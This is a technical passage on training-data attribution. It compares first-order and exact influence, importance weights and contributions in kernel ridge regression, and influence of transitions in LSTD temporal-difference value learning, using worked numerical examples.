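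Adding up scores for a group introduces another error, because each score estimates the effect of removing one example while all the others stay. Suppose 200 returns are removed from an average of 1,000, and their residuals add up to 80. The average falls by 80/800 = 0.1, but the first-order scores and the rescaled ones each add up to about 0.08. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) proposes dividing the rescaled total by the fraction of examples that remain, here 0.8, which gives 0.1. In tests on real data and on a synthetic logistic regression with 65,536 examples and 512 features, this correction was substantially more accurate than either uncorrected total, especially for larger removals.

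### Influence as target response times residual

In linear regression, first-order influence is a target response multiplied by a residual. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026) prove in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals* that this also holds for a much wider class of models. They define a matrix J whose entry Jₓⱼ is the rate at which the prediction at x changes with training target j when the model is refit. This entry equals Sₓⱼ for ridge regression and is a local version of Sₓⱼ for a neural network.

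Their proof differentiates the stationarity condition twice, once with respect to the example's weight and once with respect to its target. The second derivative of this pair gives

Jₓⱼ = −gᵀ H⁻¹ ∇(∂ℓⱼ/∂yⱼ)

which has the same g and the same H as first-order influence. Only the last factor is different. Suppose the loss depends on the parameters only through the model's output f for that example, and let ψⱼ be the gradient of this output. By the chain rule,

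∇ℓⱼ = ℓ_f ψⱼ and ∇(∂ℓⱼ/∂yⱼ) = ℓ_fy ψⱼ

where ℓ_f is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output, and ℓ_fy is the derivative of ℓ_f with respect to the target. Both vectors are multiples of ψⱼ, so influence and target response differ by a single number for each example:

Iₓⱼ = Jₓⱼ mⱼ, with mⱼ = ℓ_f/ℓ_fy

In matrix form this is I = J diag(m), which Geertsema and Geertsema call the modulation identity. For three common losses the multiplier m is the residual:

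| Loss | Formula | ℓ_f | ℓ_fy | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | ½(f − y)² | f − y | −1 | y − f |
| Logistic, where σ(f) is the predicted probability | log(1 + eᶠ) − yf | σ(f) − y | −1 | y − σ(f) |
| Poisson, for counts | eᶠ − yf | eᶠ − y | −1 | y − eᶠ |

The importance weight is proportional to the same residual, so for these losses first-order influence is the importance weight times the target response, up to a constant. The identity is exact at any stationary point with an invertible Hessian H, and it still holds if both sides use the same approximation to H. A classifier with several classes has a residual for each class, and its influence is the sum over classes of residual times target response.

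The identity also means that raising an example's weight by a small amount ε has the same first-order effect as moving its target by εrⱼ, further from the fit. Deleting the example corresponds to moving its target by −rⱼ, which puts it exactly on the fitted value. In the two-example model, the first return would move from 1 to 0.625. Refitting would then lower the prediction there to 0.39, leaving a new gap between target and prediction. Repeating the move brings the target closer to 0, the prediction of a model trained without the example. The moves shrink by a factor of Sⱼⱼ each time, and their sizes add up to rⱼ/(1 − Sⱼⱼ), as in the exact formula.

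The identity fails where ℓ_fy is zero. This happens almost everywhere for the absolute loss |y − f|, and beyond a threshold for the Huber loss, a common choice in deep reinforcement learning that is quadratic for small errors and linear for larger ones. Suppose the returns from one state are 0, 0, 0 and 10, and the threshold is 1. The estimate that minimizes the Huber loss is 1/3. Raising the 10 to 11 doesn't change the estimate, so the target response is zero. But deleting the 10 lowers the estimate to 0, so its influence is 1/3, which no multiple of the target response can equal. The importance weight is still a factor of influence here, since Iₓⱼ is always −ℓ_f times gᵀH⁻¹ψⱼ, but the other factor is no longer a target response.

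### Refitting with changed targets

People sometimes use influence to decide which labels to change. Geertsema and Geertsema cite Richardson and colleagues, who in 2023 ranked training points by their influence on a measure of fairness and flipped the labels of the highest-ranked. By the identity, influence should be a poor guide to such changes, because it multiplies the estimate's true response to a label change by a residual that doesn't depend on the new label. If the second return in the two-example model rises from 0 to 0.1, the estimate at s rises by 0.025, but multiplying the change in the return by first-order influence predicts a fall of 0.003.

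To measure this failure, they trained a network with one hidden layer until the gradient was nearly zero, changed one randomly chosen training target, and continued training from the same parameters until the network converged again. They then compared the shift in each test prediction with the shifts predicted by J and by influence. They repeated this for 100 changes in each of five runs (20 changes on MNIST).

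The targets in Friedman #1, a synthetic regression problem, moved by 0.1 to 1 standard deviation in either direction. The labels in MAGIC and HIGGS, binary classification problems from gamma-ray astronomy and particle physics, moved by 0.01 to 0.30 towards the other class. For the handwritten digits of MNIST, a probability of 0.01 to 0.30 moved from the true class to a random other class. The score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average shift.

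| Data | Training examples | R² of J | R² of influence | Correlation of influence with actual shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman #1 | 2,000 | 0.998 | −0.416 | 0.02 |
| MAGIC | 14,265 | 1.000 | −0.203 | −0.08 |
| HIGGS | 1,000,000 | 0.991 | −0.208 | 0.03 |
| MNIST | 2,000 | 0.924 | −0.203 | −0.37 |

The residuals account for the near-zero correlations in the first three rows. A network that fits well predicts too high about as often as too low, so multiplying by the residual makes the sign of the predicted shift close to random. On MNIST, influence is the same whichever class the new label is. Its predicted shifts were also about a tenth as large as the real ones, because the network typically gave a training image's true class a probability of about 0.92, which left small residuals.

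The paper also tests a more practical case with the California Housing data, which record the median house value in 20,640 districts but list any value above $500,000 as $500,001. This cap affects 965 districts. Geertsema and Geertsema trained a network on 15,480 districts, raised the capped values by between 5 and 50 percent, and refitted. Across the 5,160 other districts, J predicted the shifts in the network's estimates with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00, compared with 0.21 to 0.27 for influence. Influence did better here than in the other tests, possibly because a model tends to predict too low for the most expensive districts, which would give many of the changed examples residuals of the same sign.

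All these experiments test how well influence predicts the effect of changing targets, which it was not built to predict. None of them involved removing a training example, so the negative scores are not evidence that influence fails for removal. Geertsema and Geertsema acknowledge that influence correctly measures sensitivity to the weights of examples. For removal, J would be the misleading score, because an example that the model fits perfectly can have a large target response even though removing it changes nothing.

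Software for influence functions can compute J with a small change, by using the gradient of the model's output instead of the gradient of the loss. On HIGGS, computing how one prediction responds to each of the million targets took under 0.2 seconds on a single graphics card, after less than five minutes of preparation. These results used the exact Hessian. With the Gauss–Newton approximation, R² for J fell to between 0.93 and 0.96 on the first three datasets, and to 0.74 on MNIST.

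### Prediction error times prediction variance

Nickl and colleagues derive the same product from Bayesian statistics, where training yields a probability distribution over parameters, called the posterior, instead of one best setting. For linear regression with noise of variance 1 and a Gaussian prior of precision λ, the posterior is Gaussian, with the ridge solution θ as its mean and H⁻¹ as its covariance matrix. The variance of the prediction at xⱼ is then φ(xⱼ)ᵀH⁻¹φ(xⱼ), which is the leverage Sⱼⱼ. An example's first-order influence on its own prediction, Sⱼⱼrⱼ, is therefore its prediction variance times its prediction error. If other data already make the variance small, even a large error changes the prediction little.

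Deletion is easy in this setting. Bayes' rule multiplies the posterior by a likelihood for each example, so removing an example means dividing its likelihood out again. For Gaussians, the division becomes a subtraction. Example j added φ(xⱼ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ to the matrix H and φ(xⱼ)yⱼ to the vector Hθ. Subtracting both and solving for the new mean θ₋ⱼ gives

θ − θ₋ⱼ = H₋ⱼ⁻¹ φ(xⱼ) rⱼ, where H₋ⱼ = H − φ(xⱼ)φ(xⱼ)ᵀ

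The exact influence of the example on its own prediction is again a variance times an error, but the variance is that of the prediction under the model fitted without the example. This variance equals Sⱼⱼ/(1 − Sⱼⱼ), which already includes the leverage correction. For a different state x, the covariance between the predictions at x and xⱼ replaces the variance.

The memory-perturbation equation extends this subtraction to models with an approximate posterior. It estimates the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up their natural gradients, which are loss gradients adjusted for the shape of that posterior. This amounts to reversing a training step on those examples. If the approximate posterior is a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters with covariance H⁻¹, the equation gives first-order influence. Other training algorithms lead to other matrices in place of H⁻¹, and plain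 stochastic gradient descent leads to no matrix, only the loss gradient. Because the equation doesn't rely on the stationarity condition, it also applies during training.

Nickl and colleagues tested estimates of how removing a training example changes the model's prediction for that example. On three image datasets, these estimates correlated well with the changes after actual retraining. A small fraction of the examples accounted for most of the large changes, and many of these examples looked mislabelled or ambiguous. Nickl and colleagues also added the estimated changes to the fitted values to get a leave-one-out estimate of the model's error on new data, without retraining for individual examples. This estimate almost perfectly matched the loss on a separate test set as they varied the strength of the penalty.

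## Why the two scores rank examples differently

In kernel ridge regression, training example j contributes αⱼk(xⱼ, x) to the estimate at x, where αⱼ is its importance weight. Its influence is αⱼ times a different number in place of k(xⱼ, x), so the two scores disagree only because of that number.

### One weight, two multipliers

Write G for K + λI, so that the weights solve Gα = y, and let the subscript −j mean "without example j". In the full fit, the equations for the other examples are

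G₋ⱼα₋ⱼ + αⱼkⱼ = y₋ⱼ

where kⱼ lists the similarities of those examples to xⱼ. If example j is gone, their new weights α′ solve G₋ⱼα′ = y₋ⱼ. Subtracting one equation from the other gives the change in their weights:

α′ − α₋ⱼ = αⱼG₋ⱼ⁻¹kⱼ

Deleting example j therefore does two things to the estimate at x. It takes away the term αⱼk(xⱼ, x), and it changes the other weights, which usually puts part of that term back. With kₓ for the similarities of the other examples to x, the influence is

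f(x) − f₋ⱼ(x) = αⱼ[k(xⱼ, x) − kₓᵀG₋ⱼ⁻¹kⱼ]

The second term in the brackets is the prediction at x of a kernel ridge model trained on the other examples, with each example's return replaced by its similarity to xⱼ. It is the part of example j's effect on x that the rest of the data can reproduce. The whole bracket is a net similarity, equal to the raw similarity minus this reproducible part.

By the usual formula for inverting a matrix in blocks, the net similarity equals Sₓⱼ/(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ, where Sₓⱼ is the target response. The two scores are then

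contribution = αⱼ × k(xⱼ, x)

influence = αⱼ × Sₓⱼ/(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ

The leave-one-out formula Sₓⱼrⱼ/(1 − Sⱼⱼ) gives the same result, because rⱼ = λαⱼ and 1 − Sⱼⱼ = λ(G⁻¹)ⱼⱼ. *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime* (Zhang and Zhang, 2021) uses an equivalent expression to predict how deleting training examples affects very wide two-layer networks, which behave almost like kernel ridge regression. For networks with 80,000 hidden units, the correlation between the predictions and the results of retraining was above 0.99 on two small image tasks.

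Net similarity can be negative even when raw similarity is zero. In the earlier two-example model, the second example has no raw similarity to state t, but its net similarity is −0.267. Multiplying that by the example's weight of −0.25 gives +0.067, the same influence that refitting produced.

### A surprising return and a lone visit

Suppose an agent has visited state P ten times, with a return of 0 on nine visits and 1 on the other, and state Q once, with a return of 1. Similarity is 1 between visits to the same state and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.1. The fitted value is 1/10.1 ≈ 0.099 at P and 1/1.1 ≈ 0.909 at Q. The table gives each example's scores for the value of its own state.

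| | P's return of 1 | Each return of 0 at P | Q's return of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual | 0.901 | −0.099 | 0.091 |
| Importance weight | 9.01 | −0.990 | 0.909 |
| Leverage | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.909 |
| Net similarity | 0.011 | 0.011 | 1 |
| First-order influence | 0.089 | −0.0098 | 0.083 |
| Influence | 0.099 | −0.011 | 0.909 |

P's return of 1 has about ten times the importance weight of Q's return, but Q's return has about nine times the influence. Even the returns of 0 at P have larger absolute weights than Q's return. Ranking the eleven examples by absolute weight therefore puts the most influential one last.

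The net similarities explain the reversal. The nine other visits to P can reproduce 98.9 percent of the odd return's effect there, which leaves it a net similarity of 0.011. No other example provides information about Q, so the lone visit to Q keeps its full similarity of 1. Within P, all ten examples have the same net similarity, and the two scores rank them in the same order.

First-order influence scores P's odd return slightly higher than Q's return, 0.089 to 0.083. It underestimates the true influence by a fraction equal to the leverage, which is 9.9 percent at P and 90.9 percent at Q. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) prove in *Most Influential Subset Selection* that first-order influence can fail to pick the single most influential example even in linear regression, where many researchers had considered it accurate. This can happen even when first-order influence correlates highly with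 the true effects over a whole dataset, because the error is largest for the extreme examples that people most want to find.

The contributions at P nearly cancel, as they did in the earlier example of four returns from one state. The one nonzero return contributes 9.01 and the nine zeros together contribute −8.91, which leaves a value estimate of 0.099. The largest contribution is 91 times that estimate.

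These influences are all on the value of the example's own state. P's odd return has no influence on Q's value. At an unvisited state that resembles both P and Q, P's odd return has more influence than Q's return only if the state is more than about nine times as similar to P as to Q. Here, one state's data can affect another state's value only if the two states are similar, but with bootstrapping a transition can also link states that have nothing in common.

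### Repeated examples and isolated ones

If all ten returns at P are 1, the estimate is 0.990, and each return contributes 0.099, a tenth of the total. Deleting one return lowers the estimate by only 0.0011, because the other nine give almost the same estimate.

*Integrated Influence* (2025) describes this as a bias in leave-one-out scores. Deleting an example removes only the information unique to it, so the information it shares with similar examples stays in the data. The paper instead alters the examples in a way that also removes the shared information. Whether 0.0011 is biased depends on its use. It is a poor way to divide credit among ten equally good returns, but it is exactly how much the estimate changes if one of them is removed.

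Zhang and Zhang saw a similar pattern in photographs when they trained networks to separate cars from planes. The planes with little influence mostly appeared against daylight skies or at airports. The most influential ones had more varied backgrounds, such as grassland, dusk or midnight. They also found that first-order influence was less accurate for training images in sparse regions of the data, as one would expect if those images have high leverage.

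Influence can fail to detect an isolated example that has a copy. Suppose that the return of 1 at Q is a recording error that entered the data twice. The estimate at Q is then 0.952. Deleting either copy lowers it by only 0.043, while deleting both lowers it to zero. The importance weights don't reveal the problem either, since each copy's weight is just 0.476. Statisticians call this masking, and Hu and colleagues note that it affects Cook's distance and similar tools, which can detect a single outlier but are less reliable with several.

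### Close fits

The strength of the penalty affects the two scores differently. The next table uses the original data again, with nine zeros and a single 1 at P, and compares P's return of 1 with Q's.

| λ | Weight, P | Weight, Q | First-order, P | First-order, Q | Influence, P | Influence, Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.909 | 0.5 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.091 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 9.01 | 0.909 | 0.089 | 0.083 | 0.099 | 0.909 |
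| 0.01 | 90.0 | 0.990 | 0.090 | 0.0098 | 0.100 | 0.990 |

At λ = 1, first-order influence ranks the two examples correctly. As λ falls, first-order influence at Q shrinks with the residual, as it did in the two-example model, while the true influence rises towards 1. Geertsema and Geertsema call this "interpolation collapse". They show that in kernel ridge regression with an invertible K, every example's first-order influence goes to zero as λ does. This condition fails at P because its ten visits are identical inputs. No function can fit both 0 and 1 at the same state, so P's residuals do not go to zero however weak the penalty is, and dividing them by λ makes the weights grow without limit.

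Zhang and Zhang show that, apart from a small correction, the error of first-order influence is at least a fraction λₘᵢₙ/(λₘᵢₙ + λ) of the true effect, where λₘᵢₙ is the smallest eigenvalue of K and λ is the strength of the penalty. On two image datasets, with λ between 1/16 and 16, the actual errors followed this bound well. First-order influence is therefore least reliable for models with weak penalties.

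A close fit at the query can also produce tiny scores, for a different reason. Yeh and colleagues found that for over 30 percent of their CIFAR-10 test images, every training example had a computed influence of exactly zero, while their own scores were not close to zero. They attribute this to numerical instability and the flatness of the loss. They measured influence on the test image's loss. To first order, this is the influence on the network's output times the slope of the loss there, and that slope is near zero when a prediction is confident and correct. These zeros therefore don't show that removing a training example would leave the output unchanged, and the output is what matters for a value estimate.

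### Why influences do not add up

The derivation for one example also works for a group. If D is the set of deleted examples, the influence of the group is

f(x) − f₋D(x) = Σ αⱼ × (net similarity of xⱼ to x, given only the examples outside D)

where the sum runs over the examples in D. The weights are the same as before. But the influence of a single example allows the other members of the group to reproduce its effect, and in a group deletion those members are gone too. If D is the whole dataset, nothing is left to reproduce anything, and each net similarity is just the raw similarity. The contributions of all the examples therefore add up to the influence of the entire training set, because a ridge model with no data predicts zero everywhere.

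The case of ten returns of 1 at P shows how much this matters:

| Returns deleted | Sum of single influences | Sum of first-order influences | With second-order term | Actual fall in the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0011 | 0.0010 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 5 | 0.0054 | 0.0049 | 0.0073 | 0.0097 |
| 9 | 0.0098 | 0.0088 | 0.0167 | 0.081 |
| 10 | 0.0109 | 0.0098 | 0.0195 | 0.990 |

Deleting nine of the ten returns has little effect on the value estimate, but deleting the last one then lowers it by 0.909. Hu and colleagues prove that deleting c identical copies of an example with leverage h has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of deleting one copy. Here h is 0.099, so deleting all ten returns has 910 times the effect of deleting one.

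The second-order term, which adds an interaction for every pair of examples in the group, comes from *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2020). The table uses the form that Hu and colleagues give for linear regression. Basu and colleagues' version also rescales the remaining examples to keep the total weight constant. They tested it with logistic regression on MNIST. When they removed more than 36 percent of the training data at random, the second-order term almost always improved the correlation with actual retraining by more than 40 percent. For groups from a single class, whose members resemble one another, the improvement was at least 15 percent at every group size. The table suggests a limit to this approach. The term closes half the gap when we remove five of the ten returns, but almost none of it when we remove all ten, because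 pairwise interactions can't represent the loss of everything known about a state.

Sums of influences can instead overestimate the effect of adding data. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) points out that two near-duplicates may each look highly influential, although adding both has about the same effect as adding one. If the data contained no visits to P, a single return of 1 would raise the estimate there from 0 to 0.909. Ten such effects add up to 9.09, but ten returns of 1 would raise the estimate only to 0.990. Selecting the training examples with the highest individual scores therefore tends to produce a redundant set.

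The effects of deletions can also overlap. In the two-example model, the influences at state t were 0.60 and 0.067, but deleting both examples lowers the estimate by 0.60 rather than by their sum, 0.667, because the second example affected t only through the first. Hu and colleagues prove that deleting two examples can even shift an estimate less than deleting just one of them, although each deletion alone shifts it in the same direction.

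They analyse a remedy that Kuschnig and colleagues proposed in 2021, which is to delete the most influential example, refit the model, recompute the scores and repeat. In tests on the strength of concrete, a synthetic waveform dataset and MNIST, the groups selected this way had a larger average effect than groups chosen from a single ranking, at every group size tested. But the procedure cannot restore an example it has already deleted. Suppose P has ten returns of 1, Q has one return of 0.9, and the aim is to lower the sum of the estimates at P and Q as far as possible by deleting ten examples. The procedure first deletes Q's return, which has by far the largest influence, and then nine of P's. This lowers the sum by 0.899, whereas deleting all ten returns at P would lower it by 0.990.

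### Choosing a score for a question

Importance weights are the right score for finding records that clash with the rest of the data. P's return belongs at the top of the ranking by weight, because nine other visits to the same state suggest that it is unusual. It may be a mistake or a rare success, and we can't tell which from the weight alone.

A record's influence is needed to determine whether a particular value estimate depends on that record. The value of Q depends entirely on one return, but ranking records by prediction error would not reveal this, because the model has no other data for Q that conflicts with that return. When deleting a batch of records, such as all the episodes from a faulty sensor, the right quantity is the influence of the batch as a group.

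First-order influence is correct for small changes in weight. Giving P's odd return 1 percent more weight in training would raise the estimate at P by 0.00089, while the same change to Q's return would raise the estimate at Q by 0.00083. Ranking P's return above Q's is therefore correct for this change, even though deleting them gives the reverse order.

A contribution correctly measures an example's share of the sum that makes up the current estimate. It also ranks examples by the effect of one more training step on each, but that order may change when the model is refit. Li and colleagues found almost no correlation between rankings by the effect of one such step and by first-order influence, which allows the whole model to readjust.

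None of these scores can show whether Q's return is typical, but another visit to Q would help. If that visit gave a return of 0, the estimate would fall from 0.909 to 0.476, and the importance weight of the first return would rise from 0.909 to 5.24.

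## Values learned by bootstrapping

In all the examples so far, the training targets were recorded returns, which do not change when the model is refitted. A TD target contains the learned value V(s′), so deleting one transition can change the targets of other transitions. A regression formula that treats the targets as fixed misses these changes.

### A fixed point instead of a minimum

Least-squares temporal-difference learning, or LSTD, is the easiest bootstrapping method to analyse. The model is linear, with V(s) = w·φ(s). For transition j, write φⱼ for the features of its state and φ′ⱼ for those of its next state, with φ′ⱼ = 0 if the episode ends. The TD error is

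δⱼ = rⱼ + γw·φ′ⱼ − w·φⱼ

An ordinary TD update moves w a little way in the direction φⱼδⱼ. LSTD goes straight to the w at which the updates from all the transitions cancel:

Σⱼ φⱼδⱼ = 0

Writing out δⱼ turns this into the linear equations Aw = b, where

A = Σⱼ φⱼ(φⱼ − γφ′ⱼ)ᵀ and b = Σⱼ φⱼrⱼ

If γ = 0, A is the matrix of ordinary linear regression. Otherwise A is generally not symmetric, so it cannot be the Hessian of a loss. The solution is a fixed point, a set of values consistent with the targets computed from them. Duan, Wang and Wainwright (2021), in *Optimal policy evaluation using kernel-based temporal difference methods*, point out that LSTD is also a case of instrumental-variable regression, a standard method in econometrics. The reward is the outcome, φⱼ − γφ′ⱼ is the regressor and φⱼ is the instrument.

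The derivation of first-order influence needs only the equations. Giving transition j slightly more weight adds a small multiple of φⱼδⱼ to the sum above, and w must shift to bring the sum back to zero. Since the sum changes by −A for each unit of change in w, the parameters move at the rate A⁻¹φⱼδⱼ. The first-order influence of transition j on the value of s is therefore

φ(s)ᵀA⁻¹φⱼδⱼ

This is again a response times an error, with the TD error in place of the residual. The response, φ(s)ᵀA⁻¹φⱼ, is how much V(s) changes when the reward rⱼ rises by one unit, including any change that comes through the values of other states.

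*Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations* (2021) derives a different influence function for linear TD learning to study errors in the observed states. Its formula also includes the TD error but multiplies it by a different factor. This is because the derivation treats the solution as the minimizer of ‖b − Aw‖² and adds the transition's own squared term to that objective, rather than giving the transition more weight in the TD equations.

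### Deleting a transition

Let w₋ⱼ be the solution without transition j, and let eⱼ be the TD error that w₋ⱼ makes on the missing transition. Subtracting the equations for w₋ⱼ from those for w gives

w − w₋ⱼ = A⁻¹φⱼeⱼ

To express eⱼ through the ordinary TD error, take the inner product of both sides with φⱼ − γφ′ⱼ. The left side becomes eⱼ − δⱼ, and solving for eⱼ gives

eⱼ = δⱼ/(1 − hⱼ), where hⱼ = (φⱼ − γφ′ⱼ)ᵀA⁻¹φⱼ

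The exact influence is the first-order influence divided by 1 − hⱼ. As in regression, the hⱼ add up to the number of parameters if A is invertible. Unlike leverages in regression, however, hⱼ can fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

Suppose a model has a single feature, which is 1 in one state and 2 in another, so the second state's value is always twice the first's. The first transition goes from the first state to the second with no reward, and the second goes from the first state to the end of the episode with a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, A is −0.8 + 1 = 0.2 and w is 5. The second transition has a TD error of 1 − 5 = −4 and an h of 5. Its first-order influence on the first state's value is −20, but its exact influence is −20/(1 − 5) = +5. Slightly more weight on this transition would lower the estimate, but deleting the transition also lowers it, from 5 to 0. The deletion makes A negative,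 so ordinary TD updates on the remaining transition would diverge if started from any nonzero w.

A whole trajectory can be deleted in the same way, by subtracting all its terms from A and b. *Adaptive Lambda Least-Squares Temporal Difference Learning* (2016) does this to choose λ, the parameter in LSTD(λ) that blends TD targets with Monte Carlo returns. The method solves the equations without each trajectory in turn, then chooses λ using the errors between the resulting predictions and the deleted trajectory's returns.

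### Visits times error

In a lookup table, each state has its own parameter, and the formula has a simple interpretation. Let n(u) be the number of recorded transitions from state u. Imagine starting in s and moving at random according to the recorded frequencies, and let M(s, u) be the expected number of visits to u, with a visit after t steps counting as γᵗ. The start counts as a visit, so M(s, s) is at least 1. The first-order influence of transition j is then

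M(s, sⱼ) × δⱼ/n(sⱼ)

A transition matters to V(s) if a recorded path leads from s to its starting state, its outcome differs from the current estimate, and few other transitions start from the same state. An importance weight contains only the error, which is the difference between the outcome and the current estimate. In a lookup table, hⱼ stays between 0 and 1 and sums to 1 over the transitions from any one state. If no recorded path returns to sⱼ, hⱼ is 1/n(sⱼ).

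Suppose γ is 0.9 and a log contains separately recorded transitions from three states, S, X and Y. All ten transitions from S lead to X with no reward. Two transitions from X end the episode, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. Two transitions from Y also end the episode, one with a reward of 10 and the other with a reward of 0. The estimates are V(X) = 0.5, V(Y) = 5 and V(S) = 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

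| Transition | TD error | M(S, state) | First-order influence on V(S) | Influence on V(S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S to X (each of ten) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X, reward 1 | +0.5 | 0.9 | +0.225 | +0.45 |
| X, reward 0 | −0.5 | 0.9 | −0.225 | −0.45 |
| Y, reward 10 | +5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Y, reward 0 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Y's transitions have errors ten times as large as X's, and so ten times the importance weight, but they have no influence on V(S) because no recorded path leads from S to Y. Deleting X's rewarded transition lowers V(S) from 0.45 to zero. X and S share no features here, and only the transitions from S connect them.

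Y has no influence in this log, but S may still lead to Y in reality. If S went to Y 5 percent of the time, there would be about a 60 percent chance of not seeing that transition in ten observations. If we add an eleventh observation in which S goes to Y, V(S) rises to 0.818, and the rewarded transitions at X and Y have the same influence, 0.409 each. Their influence is equal because Y is one-tenth as likely as X to follow S, but errors at Y are ten times as large.

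### Errors move to where the surprise happened

Bootstrapping also changes which records have large importance weights. As in the earlier comparison, an unexpected reward after X adds to the Monte Carlo residual at S, but produces a TD error only at X. The Monte Carlo residual at a state is the discounted sum of the TD errors from that state onwards. If a researcher ranks the episodes in a log by their Monte Carlo residuals and the transitions by their TD errors, the top-ranked transitions may not be in the top-ranked episodes.

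A Monte Carlo estimate of V(S) can depend only on episodes that visited S. An LSTD estimate also uses transitions from X that belong to other episodes. Mou and Qian (2024), in *Temporal difference learning adapts to incomplete coverage*, study what this pooling gains for undiscounted lookup-table values. For a fixed problem and many trajectories, the variance of the TD estimate at s is approximately

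Σᵤ M(s, u)² σ²(u)/n(u)

where σ²(u) is the variance of the TD error at u under the true values, and M and n(u) take their expected values. Replacing these quantities with their estimates from the data gives the sum of the squared first-order influences of all the transitions. In the example, the two transitions from X give 2 × 0.225² = 0.101, or a standard error of about 0.32. This is only a rough figure with two observations, and it leaves out the chance that S sometimes leads to Y.

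Mou and Qian tested the estimators on a random network of 100,000 states, with 4,000 simulated datasets at each sample size. At the most visited state, TD already had a lower mean squared error than Monte Carlo when the data covered fewer than half of the states. At the largest sample size, TD's error was about a sixth of Monte Carlo's. They also prove that, in the worst case, rarely visited states cause unavoidable error even if the data cover the target state well. A small sum of squared influences is therefore weak evidence of accuracy when S might lead to states that rarely appear in the log.

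### Links with no error

Every transition from S has a TD error of zero, because V(S) is exactly 0.9 × V(X). Deleting one of the ten transitions changes nothing, since the other nine still show that S leads to X, but deleting all ten removes the only evidence about S.

Now suppose the log contains only one transition from S. V(S) is still 0.45 and the TD error is still zero, but h is now 1, so the exact formula gives 0/0. Without this transition, no equation contains V(S), so LSTD no longer determines it. The change in V(S) then depends on what value the program assigns to a state with no data. Mou and Qian set it to zero. Gottesman and colleagues do the same in a nearest-neighbour method when the deleted transition was the only neighbour. Under that convention, the transition's influence is the full 0.45.

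An importance weight would be zero in both cases, and so would a replay priority based on the absolute TD error. The error is zero with one observation because the program set V(S) equal to that observation's target, and with ten because their targets are all the same.

Showing that transition j is dispensable requires both a zero error, δⱼ = 0, and a matrix A that stays invertible without the transition, which means that hⱼ must not equal 1. If δⱼ = 0, the old w still solves the equations after transition j is removed, but LSTD may have many other solutions if A is no longer invertible. For the support vector machine, a zero weight was enough to prove that an example was dispensable because the problem had only one solution.

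In a lookup table with γ < 1, counting the observations of a state is enough to check this, because any state with at least one remaining transition keeps a well-defined value. Counting is not enough without discounting. Suppose a state has two recorded transitions, one back to itself with no reward and one to the end of the episode with a reward of 1. Its value is 1 and both TD errors are zero. The loop has an h of 0 and can be deleted without changing the value. The exit has an h of 1, and deleting it removes the only recorded way out of the state. Mou and Qian avoid this problem by using complete trajectories, which guarantee a recorded path from every observed state to the end. Deleting whole trajectories preserves that guarantee, but deleting single transitions may not.

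Gottesman and colleagues found that logs often contain a sequence of influential transitions where removing any one has the same effect as removing them all. For example, suppose a state leads to a reward through three transitions that each appear only once in the log. Each transition has a TD error of zero and an influence equal to the state's whole value, so the three influences add up to three times that value. Gottesman and colleagues propose showing an expert just one transition from such a sequence, since checking it also covers the effect of the others.

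### Kernels and the lone link

A penalty removes the 0/0 and gives a TD version of the representer formula. Suppose the updates have to balance a pull towards zero instead of cancelling:

Σⱼ φⱼδⱼ = λw

As in kernel ridge regression, dividing by λ gives a weighted sum over the training data:

V(s) = Σⱼ αⱼk(sⱼ, s), with αⱼ = δⱼ/λ

The importance weight αⱼ now has the TD error in place of the residual. The weights solve

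(K − γK′ + λI)α = r

where K contains the similarities between the recorded states, and K′ contains the similarities of each next state to the recorded states. The only new part is γK′, which carries values from one state to another. Duan and colleagues analyse a regularised kernel form of LSTD that likewise reduces to a linear system in kernel matrices, and to ordinary LSTD when the kernel is linear.

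V(S) in the original example is 0.424 when λ = 0.1 and similarity is 1 between visits to the same state and 0 otherwise. The next table gives each transition's scores for that value.

| Transition | Importance weight | Contribution to V(S) | Influence on V(S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to X (each of ten) | 0.042 | 0.042 | 0.0005 |
| X, reward 1 | 5.24 | 0 | 0.424 |
| X, reward 0 | −4.76 | 0 | −0.386 |
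| Y, reward 10 | 52.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Y, reward 0 | −47.6 | 0 | 0 |

The contributions still add up exactly to V(S), but they all come from the ten links. X's transitions contribute nothing because X has no similarity to S, even though the reward at X is the only reason S has any value. Ranking by weight puts Y first and ranking by contribution puts the links first, but neither ranking identifies the transition whose removal would reduce V(S) to zero.

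As before, influence equals the weight times a net similarity, but the matrix is no longer symmetric. The net similarity of X's rewarded transition to S is 0.081, even though the raw similarity is zero, because the −γK′ term records that S leads to X.

With only one link from S, the same penalty gives V(S) = 0.390 and a TD error of 0.039 on the link. Removing the link makes V(S) zero, so the link's influence is 0.390. As λ shrinks, the TD error goes to zero while the influence approaches 0.45. The penalty resolves the 0/0 by giving states without data a default value of zero. A different default would give a different influence, and the data cannot determine which is right.

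### An older meaning of influence

Researchers in control theory used the factor M(s, u) before anyone used it to attribute values to data. In *Influence and Variance of a Markov Chain*, Munos and Moore (1999) used "influence" to mean how much changes at one state affect the value function at other states. Their 2002 definition concerns changes in reward. If the reward on every visit to u rises by one unit, V(s) rises by one unit for each expected discounted visit to u, so the influence of u on s is M(s, u).

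Munos and Moore needed to store a value function for a system with continuous states. The usual solution is to divide the states into cells, and a program must decide which cells to split further. To make that decision, their method combines a cell's influence on other cells with a measure of how much future rewards vary. They illustrated it with a car climbing a hill, a space shuttle and a meeting between aeroplanes. According to *When Do Differences Matter?*, a later paper on grouping similar states, their approach requires an existing model of the system's dynamics and rewards. The transition probabilities therefore don't come from a log, so there are no records to delete.

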